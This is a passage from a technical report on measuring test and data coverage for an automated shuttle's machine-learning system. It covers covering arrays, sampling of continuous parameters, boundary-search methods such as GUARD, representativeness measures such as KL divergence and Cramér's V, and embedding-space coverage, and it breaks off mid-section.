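Group size is a more serious problem. The comparison uses the share of training combinations missing from each group, the correctly classified examples and the errors, and a small group will miss more combinations simply because it is small. On the rice data, one classifier was right about 92 percent of the time, which leaves roughly 700 correct examples and 60 errors. The difference nearly vanished only for a classifier that was right 48 percent of the time, which made the two groups almost equal in size. Group size therefore probably explains at least part of the apparent ability to anticipate errors. A fairer test would compare the errors with equally large random samples of correct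 examples.

### Impossible combinations

Impossible combinations must not lower the team's measured coverage. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) therefore defines a test suite as a set of tests that all satisfy the stated constraints. The shuttle team's rule excludes pedestrians closing at more than 50 km/h in the lowest speed bin. This rule involves three attributes, so it removes one triple and leaves 7,679. All 720 pairs remain, because any two of the three values can occur together. Excluding a pair would also remove the 32 triples that contain it.

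Engineers should enter the constraints before the software builds the array. If they delete an impossible test afterwards, they may lose valid combinations that no other test covers. For example, a test with the impossible pedestrian still contains 45 valid pairs.

### Choosing t

Testing usually starts with pairs of conditions, and EASA asks applicants to cover all pairs of ODD parameters. But Kuhn and colleagues warn in the 2010 guide that pairwise testing may miss 10 to 40 percent or more of faults, and they consider it insufficient for mission-critical software. The 2004 paper suggests testing combinations of four to six parameters, depending on how dependable the system must be.

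The testing budget often determines how many conditions are tested in combination, as *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) acknowledges. At one minute per simulated test, the shuttle's arrays would take half an hour for pairs, two and a half hours for triples and eleven hours for four-way combinations. Each further step requires roughly four times as many tests, so five-way coverage would take about two days and six-way coverage about a week. On a test track, where each test might take an hour to set up, even the 151 tests for triples would be a major campaign.

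The team can use a different t for different attributes. ACTS can cover four-way combinations of some attributes and only pairs of the rest. The team could use the higher setting for light, road surface, visibility and type of road user, which together determine much of what the camera captures. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a related measure, k-projection coverage, which also uses expert knowledge to limit the number of combinations.

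A higher t also helps in testing a learned system because it repeats the smaller combinations under varied conditions. In the 657-test array, each pair appears about 41 times on average and at least 16 times. If the shuttle misses one cyclist in ten on snow, 41 independent tests with a cyclist on snow have about a 99 percent chance of showing at least one failure. The shuttle team could run the four-way array in simulation and repeat the 30 pairwise tests on a track, where real snow and darkness affect the camera.

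## Sampling continuous parameters

A covering array specifies which bins to combine, but not which values to use within them. A test in the 10–20 km/h speed bin, for example, could run at 11 or 19 km/h. Speed, distance, rainfall and visibility are continuous, so there are infinitely many possible tests and the shuttle team has to choose some of them.

Each test corresponds to a point with one coordinate per parameter. Engineers usually rescale every parameter to run from 0 to 1. For example, if a shuttle's speed ranges from 0 to 30 km/h, a speed of 15 km/h becomes 0.5.

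*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) defines coverage in such a space as the volume verified as safe divided by the total volume. The total is the product of the lengths of the continuous ranges and the number of combinations of discrete values. With shuttle speeds of 0–30 km/h, pedestrians 0–20 metres ahead and four types of road surface, the total is 30 × 20 × 4 = 2,400. A single test is a point with no volume, so any coverage above zero depends on a proof or an assumption about what happens at parameter values near each test.

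### Choosing the points in advance

The simplest design is a grid. The team picks a few evenly spaced values of each parameter and tests every combination. Five speeds and five distances, for example, give 25 tests. If distance turns out not to matter, 20 of those tests are repeats, because the grid includes only five speeds. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) warns that a very fine grid can produce many redundant tests, while any grid leaves gaps that may hide safety violations.

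Uniform random sampling draws every value independently, with equal probability across its range. The team can stop or add tests at any time. The share of tests that fail is an unbiased estimate of the share of the space where the shuttle fails, however many parameters there are. But random points clump. If the team divides the space into 100 equal cells and draws 100 points, about 37 cells will stay empty on average.

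Latin hypercube sampling spreads the values of each parameter more evenly. For n tests, it works like this:

1. Divide the range of every parameter into n equal intervals.
2. Shuffle the list of intervals separately for each parameter.
3. For the first test, take the first interval on every list and draw a random value from each. Continue down the lists for the other tests.

Now 25 tests include 25 different speeds and 25 different distances, but the method doesn't guarantee coverage of their combinations. An unlucky shuffle can pair most of the high speeds with long distances, so the shuttle rarely drives fast towards a nearby pedestrian. The four drives that filled all forty bins of the shuttle's table had the pattern of a Latin hypercube but covered only a quarter of the pairs. A 2023 report by EASA and Collins Aerospace proposes this kind of sampling to support a completeness check. Stefani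 and colleagues object that it provides coverage only in expectation, whereas EASA's wording implies an exhaustive guarantee.

Low-discrepancy sequences place each new point in a gap between earlier ones. The Halton sequence sets the first parameter by writing the test number in base 2, reversing the digits and putting them after a binary point. Test 2, for example, is 10 in binary, which becomes 0.01, or 1/4. Tests 1 to 4 give 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8. The second parameter uses base 3, the third base 5, and so on through the prime numbers.

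A Halton sequence fills a space of a few dimensions evenly, and the team can extend it at any time. With ten parameters, its early points cover the space poorly. The ninth parameter uses base 23 and the tenth uses base 29, so both values rise together over the first 22 tests, and none of those tests combines a low value of one with a high value of the other. Shuffling the digits reduces this problem.

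### Measuring the gaps

The covering radius is the size of the largest gap. It is the greatest distance from any place in the domain to the nearest test:

ρ = max over x of (min over i of ‖x − xᵢ‖),

where x is any point in the domain and xᵢ is the i-th test. For 100 tests at the centres of a 10 × 10 grid, ρ is about 0.07, the distance from the centre of a square to its corner.

Discrepancy measures how unevenly tests are spread over the parameter space. The usual version is the largest difference, over all boxes that start at the zero corner of the space, between the share of tests in the box and the box's volume. Suppose there is one parameter, ranging from 0 to 1, and the tests are at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The interval from 0 to 0.4 contains all the tests but covers 40 percent of the range, so the discrepancy is 0.6. With tests at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, it falls to 0.125.

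The covering radius also depends on how the team scales its parameters. In the example above, rescaling every range to run from 0 to 1 treats a 3 km/h difference in shuttle speed as equal to a 2-metre difference in distance, although one may affect safety far more than the other.

### What ten parameters do to these designs

A grid with a spacing of 0.1 needs 10 tests for one parameter, 100 for two and 10¹⁰ for ten. At one minute per test, 10¹⁰ tests would take about 19,000 years. Even then, the covering radius would be 0.16, more than twice its value with two parameters.

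Arranging the tests better helps only to a limited extent. If every point in the domain is within a distance r of some test, balls of radius r around the tests must cover the whole domain. A ten-dimensional ball has a volume of about 2.55 × r¹⁰, so 1,000 tests can cover the domain only if r is at least 0.456. With two parameters, the minimum is 0.018. A point 0.456 away from the nearest test could differ from it by nearly half the range of one parameter, or by about 14 percent of the range in all ten.

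Most of a ten-dimensional domain also lies near an edge. A test set confined to the central 90 percent of each parameter's range reaches only 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, of the volume. In the other 65 percent, at least one parameter is within 5 percent of an end of its range. For the shuttle's speed, that means below 1.5 or above 28.5 km/h. These percentages are shares of the space, and real journeys may spend much less than 65 percent of their time near an edge.

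### Hulls, balls and densities

*Coverage-Driven Synthetic Data Generation for Machine Learning Assurance* (Hirschle, Kirov and colleagues, 2024) compares several geometric measures of coverage. Stefani and colleagues summarise the results in their work on representativeness.

One measure uses the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the samples. Coverage is the fraction of the domain inside the hull. The hull gives a clear outer boundary, but new samples inside it don't increase coverage. With two parameters, for example, four tests at the corners of the domain give 100 percent coverage even though the whole middle is untested. The method also scales poorly to many dimensions.

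Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate an animal's home range from recorded locations. *A survey and a new selection criterion for statistical home range estimation* (2018) describes how the convex hull encloses large areas the animal never visited. A variant called the α-convex hull excludes every area that a ball of radius α can cover without containing a recorded location. This removes much of the unvisited land, but a large α gives nearly the convex hull, and a small α breaks the range into fragments.

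Another measure draws a ball around each sample and compares the total volume of the balls with that of the domain. Hirschle and colleagues found that this can overestimate coverage and, for some radii, give values above 1. For example, with one parameter ranging from 0 to 1, tests at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and a radius of 0.2, each ball is an interval of length 0.4. The lengths add up to 1.2 because the outer two intervals extend beyond the range. If the team adds a test at 0.6 and simply sums the lengths, coverage rises to 1.6, although the new interval covers nothing new.

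The team can avoid impossible values by sampling many random points in the domain and calculating the share that lie within the radius of a test. The result still depends on the radius. In the example with three tests, the share is 100 percent for a radius of 0.2 and 60 percent for 0.1. The radius matters much more when there are more parameters. In ten dimensions, the summed volume of 1,000 balls is 0.00003 percent of the domain for a radius of 0.1, 1.5 percent for 0.3, and 249 percent for 0.5. An applicant who can choose the radius after seeing the data can report almost any figure.

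Hirschle and colleagues proposed two new measures, and one of them, based on kernel density estimation, looked promising. This technique places a smooth bump, the kernel K, on each of the n samples and adds the bumps up:

f(x) = (1 / (n hᵈ)) × Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h),

where d is the number of parameters and h is the width of the bumps. Where f is low, the data are sparse. The measure scaled better and could locate the regions with low coverage, which is more useful to the shuttle team than a percentage because it shows where to test next. However, somebody still has to choose h, and a density becomes a coverage figure only once somebody decides how low is too low.

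### Fewer tests through clustering

The designs so far give every part of a range equal attention. Weissensteiner, Stettinger and colleagues (2023) instead put more tests where traffic is more common. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, explain the method:

1. Estimate the probability distribution of each parameter from recorded traffic.
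2. Group the values with k-means clustering, which keeps the values in each group close together, and use the mean of each group as a test value.
3. Check how much the values vary within each group, and adjust the groups until each is within a set limit. The limit is stricter for more common values.
4. Credit each test value with the probability of its whole group.

If 30 percent of cyclists ride at 14–17 km/h and the group's mean is 15.6 km/h, a single test value of 15.6 km/h gives 30 percent coverage of cyclist speed. This again relies on the uniformity hypothesis, and the limit on variation keeps the groups narrow.

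Weissensteiner and Stettinger tried the method on two scenarios from recordings of one intersection. Each had four parameters: the other road user's speed, heading, lateral position and starting time. They calculated that clustering needed 83 percent fewer tests than evenly spread values in one scenario, and 76 percent fewer in the other, for the same average variation within groups. The larger reduction came mainly from treating lateral position and heading together, because they were strongly correlated.

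The comparison shows a reduction in the number of tests, but not whether the smaller set finds as many faults. It also weights the variation by probability, which favours a method that concentrates on common values. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* points out that sampling by frequency assumes that more common scenarios matter more for safety, and that it can discard rare, critical combinations. For example, cyclists rarely ride out of a side street at 35 km/h, but the shuttle team would want more than one test of this case.

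Weissensteiner and Stettinger also suggest requiring a certain coverage, such as 99.73 percent, the share of a normal distribution within three standard deviations of its mean. If ten independent parameters each reached that level, the tests would represent only 97.3 percent of cases on all ten at once. They suggest higher coverage for coarser groups. They call their measure of coarseness "residual risk", but it measures how much parameter values vary within a group, not the probability of harm. Stefani and colleagues write that the 2023 method does not account for complex interactions between parameters and remains vulnerable to growth in the number of dimensions. The later example partly addresses this criticism by treating two parameters jointly.

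*Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) instead clusters scenarios in which the road users behave alike, then removes redundant and uninteresting ones.

### Searching for the boundary between pass and fail

The team can use earlier results to choose the next test. In the earlier example with a pedestrian 8 metres ahead, the shuttle stopped in time from 21 km/h but not from 29 km/h. Suppose the team now tests the midpoint, 25 km/h, and the shuttle fails to stop in time. It then tests 23 and 24 km/h, and both pass. These three tests place the boundary between 24 and 25 km/h, whereas a grid in steps of 1 km/h would have needed seven. But this search follows only one boundary, so it would miss a software fault that also made the shuttle fail at 12 km/h.

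GUARD, from *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023), extends the idea to several parameters and continues to sample elsewhere. It is designed to divide the parameter space, without using bins, into regions where a vehicle passes, fails, or might do either. Each simulated test returns a safety margin, the smallest distance to another road user, and the vehicle passes if this is at least 1 metre.

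GUARD fits a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model predicts the margin μ at every untested point, along with an uncertainty σ that grows with distance from the tests. The predicted probability of passing is Φ((μ − γ)/σ), where γ is the 1-metre threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The procedure is:

1. Run 200 tests, each where the model is most uncertain.
2. Run the next test where 0.5σ − |μ − γ| is largest, so that it is either close to the boundary or in poorly known territory.
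3. Update the model and repeat until the budget runs out.
4. Label a point "pass" or "fail" if the model gives that result a probability of at least 70 percent, and "unknown" otherwise.

For example, if the model predicts a margin of 1.2 metres at one point with an uncertainty of 0.4, the score is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The probability of passing is 69 percent, so the outcome is still unknown. A second point with a predicted margin of 4 metres and an uncertainty of 1 scores −2.5. It will almost certainly pass, so GUARD tests the first point next.

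Tu and colleagues compared GUARD with other methods on ten traffic scenarios, such as another vehicle cutting in. Each scenario had five parameters and a budget of 1,000 tests.

| Method | Space labelled pass or fail | Failures correctly identified | Predicted passes that actually fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| Pairwise array | 92.2% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| Three-way array | 92.4% | 22.5% | 20.9% |
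| HiddenGems (boundary search over bins) | 72.8% | 14.8% | 16.0% |
| Conformal inference (bins of varying size) | 89.6% | 16.6% | 23.8% |
| GUARD | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |

GUARD found more than twice as many of the failures as any other method. With only one or two parameters, the older methods also did well because they could use narrow bins. The comparison may overstate GUARD's advantage, because Tu and colleagues saved computing time by running the simulator on a fine grid and interpolating linearly between the results. Interpolation smooths out abrupt changes, and a Gaussian process works best on a smooth surface.

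Even so, GUARD missed about 41 percent of the failures, and about one in seventeen of its pass labels was wrong. The labels are useful to a developer but far too unreliable to certify a region as safe. Raising the required probability above 70 percent would make them more reliable but leave more of the space unknown. The figures in the coverage column also reveal little by themselves, since the pairwise array labelled nearly as much of the space as GUARD but found less than half as many failures.

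Developers can also use GUARD to compare two versions of a system. When Tu and colleagues made a driving planner more aggressive, the share of the space labelled as failing rose from 18.5 to 24.0 percent. The maps showed where the older version passed and the newer one failed, including a lane change beside merging traffic that ended in a collision.

Weissensteiner and Stettinger object to letting simulation results guide the choice of tests, because differences between the simulator and the real world can misdirect the search. Their test points do not depend on the system under test, so a team can run them in parallel, on a track as well as in simulation, and reuse them for the next software version. GUARD's boundary may change with every software update. The shuttle team could reasonably use GUARD during development and keep a fixed set of points for the assessor.

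### Joining covering arrays to a search for failures

GUARD does not handle categorical attributes such as road type. The shuttle has five of these with four values each, which makes 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Building a separate map for each combination, at 1,000 tests per map, would take about a million tests, roughly the number of cells in the shuttle's table.

*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) presents Sim-ATAV, a framework that combines covering arrays for discrete parameters, such as the colour of another car, with an automated search over continuous ones. A pairwise array for the shuttle's five categories needs only 16 combinations, so running 1,000 tests for each would take 11 days at one minute per test. This would leave the other 1,008 combinations unsearched, and they could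 include a fault that occurs only when three categories take particular values.

The search relies on a score for each simulated drive. The team writes a requirement in a formal language, for example that the shuttle stays at least 1 metre from any pedestrian. The score is positive if the drive meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't, and its size shows by how much. If the shuttle's closest distance to a pedestrian is 0.4 metres, the drive scores −0.6. An optimisation program then varies the continuous parameters to lower the score.

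Tuncali and colleagues look for scores close to zero, which correspond to collisions at very low speed. A small change in the software might have prevented these "glancing" cases, so designers can learn more from them about the system's limits than from the lowest scores. The lowest score may come from a high-speed collision that no driver could have avoided, such as when a pedestrian jumps out directly in front of the vehicle.

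Sim-ATAV tests the whole loop of perception, planning and control, so it can distinguish a harmless perception error from one that leads to a collision. A later version, described in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, adds radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It can also check requirements on single components, for example that the vehicle correctly classifies a road user within one second after the road user becomes visible to the lidar.

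### Why a search for failures gives no failure rate

Suppose the shuttle brakes at 3 m/s² without delay, and the team varies its speed from 0 to 30 km/h and the distance to a pedestrian from 0 to 20 metres. The shuttle fails to stop in time in about 19 percent of this space, so about 19 of 100 uniform random tests will fail. A search for failures might find its first after ten tests, continue with similar speeds and distances, and end with 80 failures in 100. That 80 percent reflects how well the search program finds failures, and a better program would produce a higher figure for the same shuttle.

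A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because it may have missed them. Tu and colleagues cite one exception: if a model's cautious estimate of the safety margin stays positive everywhere in the space, the search can support a claim that the system passes every variation. This works only if the system has no failures in the space and the model's uncertainty estimates are right.

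The 19 percent from random testing is not the failure rate on the road either, because random testing treats every speed and distance as equally likely. If one road encounter in 1,000 falls in the failing region, the shuttle fails in 0.1 percent of encounters. To estimate the road failure rate, the team can draw tests in the proportions expected on the road, or use importance sampling, which draws dangerous conditions more often and reweights the results.

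Adaptive testing can estimate a failure rate if it is designed to. *Sequential Experimentation to Efficiently Test Automated Vehicles* (2017) also uses a Gaussian process, but selects the test with the largest expected effect on the estimated probability of crossing a safety threshold. Conditions that almost never occur have little effect on that estimate, so the method runs few tests in them, even where the vehicle would certainly crash.

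Searches for failures are still useful because developers can fix the problems they find. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) uses such a search to find critical scenarios within an ODD, which testers can repeat on a proving ground. It also argues that systems still in development need simulations of everyday driving as well as high-risk cases. The shuttle team should keep the search results separate from its random sample, since adding a few hundred deliberately chosen failures would make the sample's failure rate meaningless.

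## Comparing the data with expected operating conditions

To draw tests in the proportions expected on the road, the shuttle team needs the exposure distribution, also called the operational profile, which gives the probability of meeting each condition in real operation. Once it has this distribution, the team can check whether its data are representative.

### Finding out how often each condition occurs

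Stefani and colleagues rank the possible sources for an attribute's expected distribution in their August 2026 study of representativeness. Engineers should use representative real-world records if they have them, and otherwise data from reference simulations. If they have neither, they should look for a physical reason to expect a certain distribution, and if there is none, turn to expert knowledge or industry standards. An attribute with no source stays marked as undefined. In every case, they should document where the distribution came from and why they chose it.

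Even good records can include times when the system isn't operating. A weather station records how often it rains in the town, but if the shuttle stops running at midnight, the team should use only the data from its hours of service. For a few attributes, physical reasoning can show how often each value should occur. When two aircraft approach each other at steady speeds, the time to their closest point falls by one second every second, so a recording made at a fixed rate contains every value about equally often.

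The team must also decide which moments to count. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) distinguishes the overall distribution of inputs from their distribution given the correct output. For example, darkness might make up 30 percent of the shuttle's operating time but only 10 percent of the moments when a pedestrian is ahead. A test of pedestrian detection should use the 10 percent figure.

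Short records leave a lot of uncertainty. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, a study of systems built from several language models, express it as a range. If m of M logged cases belong to a category, its expected share lies between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s),

where s is the weight given to prior belief. With s = 2, one snowy drive in 100 gives a range of 1.0 to 2.9 percent, and ten in 1,000 give 1.0 to 1.2 percent. These ranges reflect only the choice of prior belief. Sampling error alone makes anything from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent plausible in the second case, and the true uncertainty is larger still because snowy drives tend to fall in the same few weeks.

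Errors in the exposure distribution cause errors in the mix of tests the team draws, the weights it gives to their results and the target against which it judges its data. They also affect reliability estimates. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) points out that such estimates assume the test set statistically represents the operational profile. Suppose the shuttle fails in 5 percent of encounters on snow and 0.1 percent of all others. If snow makes up 3 percent of encounters instead of the 1 percent the team assumed, the average failure rate is 0.25 percent, not 0.15 percent.

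The error matters less when failure rates are similar everywhere. Tunctürk and colleagues tested a system that extracts hazard statements for chemicals. They first assumed that 20 percent of requests would concern substances with only one such statement. When they let this share vary from 5 to 35 percent, the range of possible failure probabilities widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

### Measuring the mismatch

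Let pᵢ be the expected share of bin i, qᵢ its share in the data, and n the number of data points. Three common measures are:

χ² = n × Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ

V = √(χ² / n)

KL = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The chi-squared test (χ²) checks whether chance alone could plausibly explain the differences. Cramér's V measures the size of the differences, adjusted for sample size. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the shares as ratios and weights them by the expected share, so conditions that are scarce in the data raise it most. V and KL are both zero when the data match the target exactly. KL would be infinite if a bin were empty, so Stefani and colleagues give each empty bin a share of 10⁻⁶.

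Here is an example for the shuttle's light conditions:

| | Daylight | Dawn or dusk | Night with street lamps | Night without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 50% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| In the data | 52% | 9% | 30% | 9% |

This gives a V of 0.053 and a KL of 0.0015. EASA sets no thresholds for either, so Stefani and colleagues propose their own. They rate a V below 0.10 or a KL below 0.05 "Excellent", and a V of at least 0.40 or a KL of at least 0.50 "Fail". The two scales don't match well. For small differences, KL is about half of V², so a KL just under 0.05, which they rate "Excellent", corresponds to a V of about 0.31, which they rate "Poor".

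The result of a chi-squared test depends on the amount of data. In this example χ² = 0.0028 × n, where n is the number of drives. With four bins and the usual 5 percent significance level, the test rejects the data when χ² is above 7.8. The data pass with 1,000 drives, where χ² is 2.8, but fail with 10,000 drives in the same proportions, where χ² is 28. No real data set matches its target perfectly, so the test rejects almost any data set that is large enough.

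The test also assumes independent data points, so counting ten nearly identical camera frames of the same cyclist as ten observations exaggerates n.

Small data sets cause other problems. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes a collaboration with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, completed in 2023, on a neural network that estimates the remaining life of bearings in aircraft equipment. The project used chi-squared and several similar tests to compare the durations of flight regimes with the normal distributions prescribed in the ODD. According to Stefani and colleagues, the project's report warns that data can fail a test even when they appear to match well on a plot, and that changing the significance level can change the result. Bins with few or no expected data points make the test less reliable.

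V and KL can fail to reveal that a condition is missing from the data. If snow should make up 1 percent of the data but there is none, V is 0.10 and KL is 0.08, both of which count as "Good". Lowering the floor from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ would raise KL to 0.15, which is "Moderate". Stefani and colleagues therefore require data in every bin before they accept either measure as evidence.

### Two results that cannot both be right

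The method was tried on simulations of VerticalCAS and of a similar system that tells pilots to turn. The chi-squared test rejected the fit to the target distribution for every attribute, even the time to the closest point, which followed its uniform target almost perfectly.

The most striking result was for relative altitude, where the data filled 89.65 percent of the bins but KL was 1.04, a clear "Fail". Most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target was a normal distribution spread over the whole range of ±2,800 feet. Yet V was 0.168, or "Good". Stefani and colleagues attribute the disagreement between KL and V to KL's sensitivity to empty bins.

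That explanation fails, because their formulas do not allow such a large gap. Let p be a bin's expected share, and r its share in the data divided by p. Since both sets of shares add up to 1, KL can be written as a sum in which each bin contributes p × (r − 1 − ln r). The same bin contributes p × (r − 1)² to V². The ratio of the first contribution to the second is highest in the emptiest bins, and a floor of 10⁻⁶ limits it to about 13. KL therefore cannot exceed roughly 13 × V². For altitude, this limit is 13 × 0.168² ≈ 0.37, about a third of the reported value. Using base-2 logarithms would raise it only to 0.53. The reported KL exceeds 13 × V² for seven of the study's eight attributes.

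The reported V of 0.168 is probably the wrong figure. It would mean that every altitude band's share of the data is within 8.4 percentage points of its expected share, which is hard to reconcile with data concentrated around zero and a broad target. The V of 0.0013 for time in VerticalCAS also seems wrong. With at most 1.97 million rows, it implies a χ² below 4. With 100 bins, the test rejects only when χ² is above 123, but Stefani and colleagues report an overwhelming rejection.

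They may have also divided by the degrees of freedom, here the number of bins minus one. They mention this adjustment to V in their discussion, but their formula does not include it. Undoing the division would raise V for altitude to 1.67, a "Fail" that agrees with KL. But it would not reconcile V and KL for intruder speed or for time in VerticalCAS, so there must be another error. The bin count is also puzzling, since 89.65 percent of 100 bins is not a whole number.

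Altitude fails in any case because some of its bins are empty, but the study loses its main example of V and KL giving usefully different results. The "Fail" may also reflect the target distribution more than the data. Stefani and colleagues chose the normal distribution by expert judgement, and they concede that realistic encounters concentrate near small altitude differences. They recommend replacing it with a distribution from air traffic surveillance data.

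### Right proportions, wrong combinations

Stefani and colleagues compare one attribute at a time, which can hide a serious mismatch. Suppose the shuttle team expects heavy rain 10 percent of the time and poor visibility 10 percent of the time, usually together:

| | Expected | In the data |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain and poor visibility | 8% | 1% |
| Heavy rain only | 2% | 9% |
| Poor visibility only | 2% | 9% |
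| Neither | 88% | 81% |

The data contain heavy rain and poor visibility in the expected proportions, so V and KL are zero for both attributes. All four combinations appear, so pair coverage is 100 percent. The data would therefore pass both checks, even though they contain only an eighth of the expected cases that combine heavy rain with poor visibility. These cases are probably the hardest for the camera. Synthetic data could easily have this shortfall if the software picks each attribute independently.

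Comparing the four combinations directly reveals the problem. The KL is 0.18 ("Moderate") and the V is 0.75 ("Fail"). To compare all its attributes this way, the team would need expected shares for all 720 pairs of values, and few records are that detailed.

### Modelling how conditions depend on each other

In September 2026, Wiesbrock proposed a way to build the joint distribution from less information. The usual tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which attributes depend on which, with a probability table for each attribute. These tables grow quickly. If visibility depends on rainfall, light and season, and each of those three has four values, engineers must specify the visibility distribution for 64 combinations and revise the table whenever they split a bin.

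In Wiesbrock's method, engineers enter a distribution for each attribute, and they can often get these distributions from a weather service or railway institute. They then add rules, such as "no snow when it is warm" or "temperature follows this curve over the day". An algorithm looks for a joint distribution that preserves the individual distributions and follows the rules as closely as possible. It produces a Bayesian network from which the team can draw test cases with realistic combinations of attributes.

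A parameter β controls how strictly the attributes follow a rule. In the rain example, heavy rain and poor visibility each occur 10 percent of the time, so they could coincide anywhere from 0 to 10 percent of the time. A strict rule linking them gives 10 percent. With β = 0, the attributes are independent and coincide 1 percent of the time. Setting β to about 2.6 gives the expected 8 percent.

Someone still has to choose β, and the method treats attributes as independent unless a rule connects them. A team that forgets the link between rain and visibility will get 1 percent, which is the mistake in the table. Wiesbrock's demonstration, for automated trains, uses uniform distributions for several attributes and ignores that cars slow down near a level crossing. Wiesbrock reports that even rough statistical models did better than combinatorial test selection in earlier experiments, but has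 not yet tried the new method in depth on a real AI system.

Engineers can also use the model as a target for training data. They label a random sample of the data with the model's categories and compare the proportion in each category with the model's. They can merge categories first to save work, but the comparison then won't show differences within a merged category.

### Keeping representative and rare data apart

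Stefani and colleagues check representativeness before completeness. They argue that data added to correct the proportions would invalidate an earlier completeness check, but adding data cannot empty a cell that is already filled. Their own order causes a problem, because filling rare cells in the second step upsets proportions the team has already approved.

Separate test sets solve this, with a representative set to estimate average performance and a balanced set to estimate performance on each surface. Suppose the shuttle spends 79 percent of its time on dry roads, 19 percent on wet ones, and 1 percent each on snow and ice. The team runs 1,000 representative tests in these proportions and another 1,000 balanced tests, with 250 on each surface. If the shuttle fails 4 percent of the time on snow, the ten representative snow tests have a 66 percent chance of showing no failures, while the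 250 balanced ones will show about ten failures.

If the team merged the two sets, snow and ice would each make up 13 percent of the data. KL would be 0.25, which rates as "Moderate", but V would be 1.7, well within the "Fail" range, because V is very sensitive to an excess of rare conditions. The team should therefore apply these measures only to the representative set and judge the balanced set by the number of tests in each cell. It could also reweight the merged results, but Wiesbrock warns that this changes their statistical significance.

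Within each surface, the balanced set should still have a realistic mix of other conditions. Snow is more common in winter, when it gets dark early, so the snow cases should include more darkness. Wiesbrock's model can calculate this mix by fixing one attribute and finding the distribution of the others. Wiesbrock uses this to test groups of people separately. In one example, a train's detection system misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin once in 50 million. With equal numbers of both, the average is about one in 100 million, which meets the requirement even though the system is 200 times worse for people with dark skin.

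Wiesbrock wants training data to follow the operating proportions as well, to avoid systematic distortions, but if snow makes up only 1 percent of the data, the shuttle may have too little to learn from. Since EASA judges data against the distribution the applicant prescribes, the team could set a separate training target with more snow and document the reason. Testing on the representative set would then show whether the extra snow had made the shuttle perform worse on ordinary days.

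## Measuring coverage in a model's feature space

All the measures so far depend on attributes that somebody thought to list. Two images can fall in the same cell of the shuttle's table and still look very different. One might show a cyclist in a yellow jacket in front of a dark hedge, and the other a cyclist in grey in front of a grey wall. The team could add clothing and background to its table, but many such properties have no natural order or boundaries. Stefani and colleagues leave purely categorical attributes out of their method unless engineers can map them to a scale, for instance by turning times of day into ranges of illuminance. Similarly, two passenger messages can match in length, language and topic even though only one is ambiguous.

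Engineers can also measure coverage in a space of embeddings. An embedding is the vector that a neural network, here called the encoder, produces to represent an input. A good encoder gives similar inputs similar vectors, so engineers can measure similarity by the distance between vectors without listing any attributes. Comparing pixels directly doesn't work, because shifting an image by one pixel can change every pixel distance a lot while the image looks the same (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020, *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*).

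The shuttle team could compare its test images with images from real operation like this:

1. Choose an encoder and a whole number k, and record both before seeing any results.
2. Compute the embeddings of both sets of images.
3. Around each operating image, draw a ball that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other operating images.
4. List the balls that contain no test image, and look at the operating images at their centres.

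### Density and coverage

Naeem and colleagues designed their two measures to compare generated images with real ones. Here, operating images take the place of the real ones and test images the place of the generated ones. Let x₁ to x_N be the embeddings of the operating images, y₁ to y_M those of the test images, and rₖ(xᵢ) the radius of the ball around xᵢ. Then

coverage = (1/N) × (number of xᵢ with at least one yⱼ in their ball)

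density = (1/(kM)) × Σⱼ (number of balls that contain yⱼ)

Coverage is the share of operating images that have a test image nearby, meaning inside a ball centred on the operating image. Density measures the extent to which test images lie where operating images are common. Users don't have to choose a radius, because the balls are small where operating images are crowded and large where they are sparse.

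For example, suppose the embedding is a single number and k = 2. Three operating images show cyclists by day, with embeddings of 1, 2 and 3, and three show cyclists at night, with embeddings of 8, 9 and 10. The team has five daytime test images, at 1.2, 1.6, 2, 2.4 and 2.8, and one corrupted test image at 18.

| Operating image | Distance to second-nearest | Ball | Tests inside |
|---|---|---|---|
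| 1 | 2 | −1 to 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 to 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 to 10 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 8 to 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 to 12 | 0 |

Three of the six balls contain a test, so coverage is 50 percent. Density is 15 / (2 × 6) = 1.25. It exceeds 1 because the tests cluster in the daytime region, even though none shows a cyclist at night. Coverage is therefore more useful than density for finding gaps. *Data-Driven Modeling of Noise Time Series with Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) notes that Naeem and colleagues do not explain how to interpret densities far above 1, and *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found density unreliable for increasingly large samples.

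### Why a perfect match scores 0.97

Even if both sets come from the same distribution, some balls will be empty by chance. Naeem and colleagues derive the expected value:

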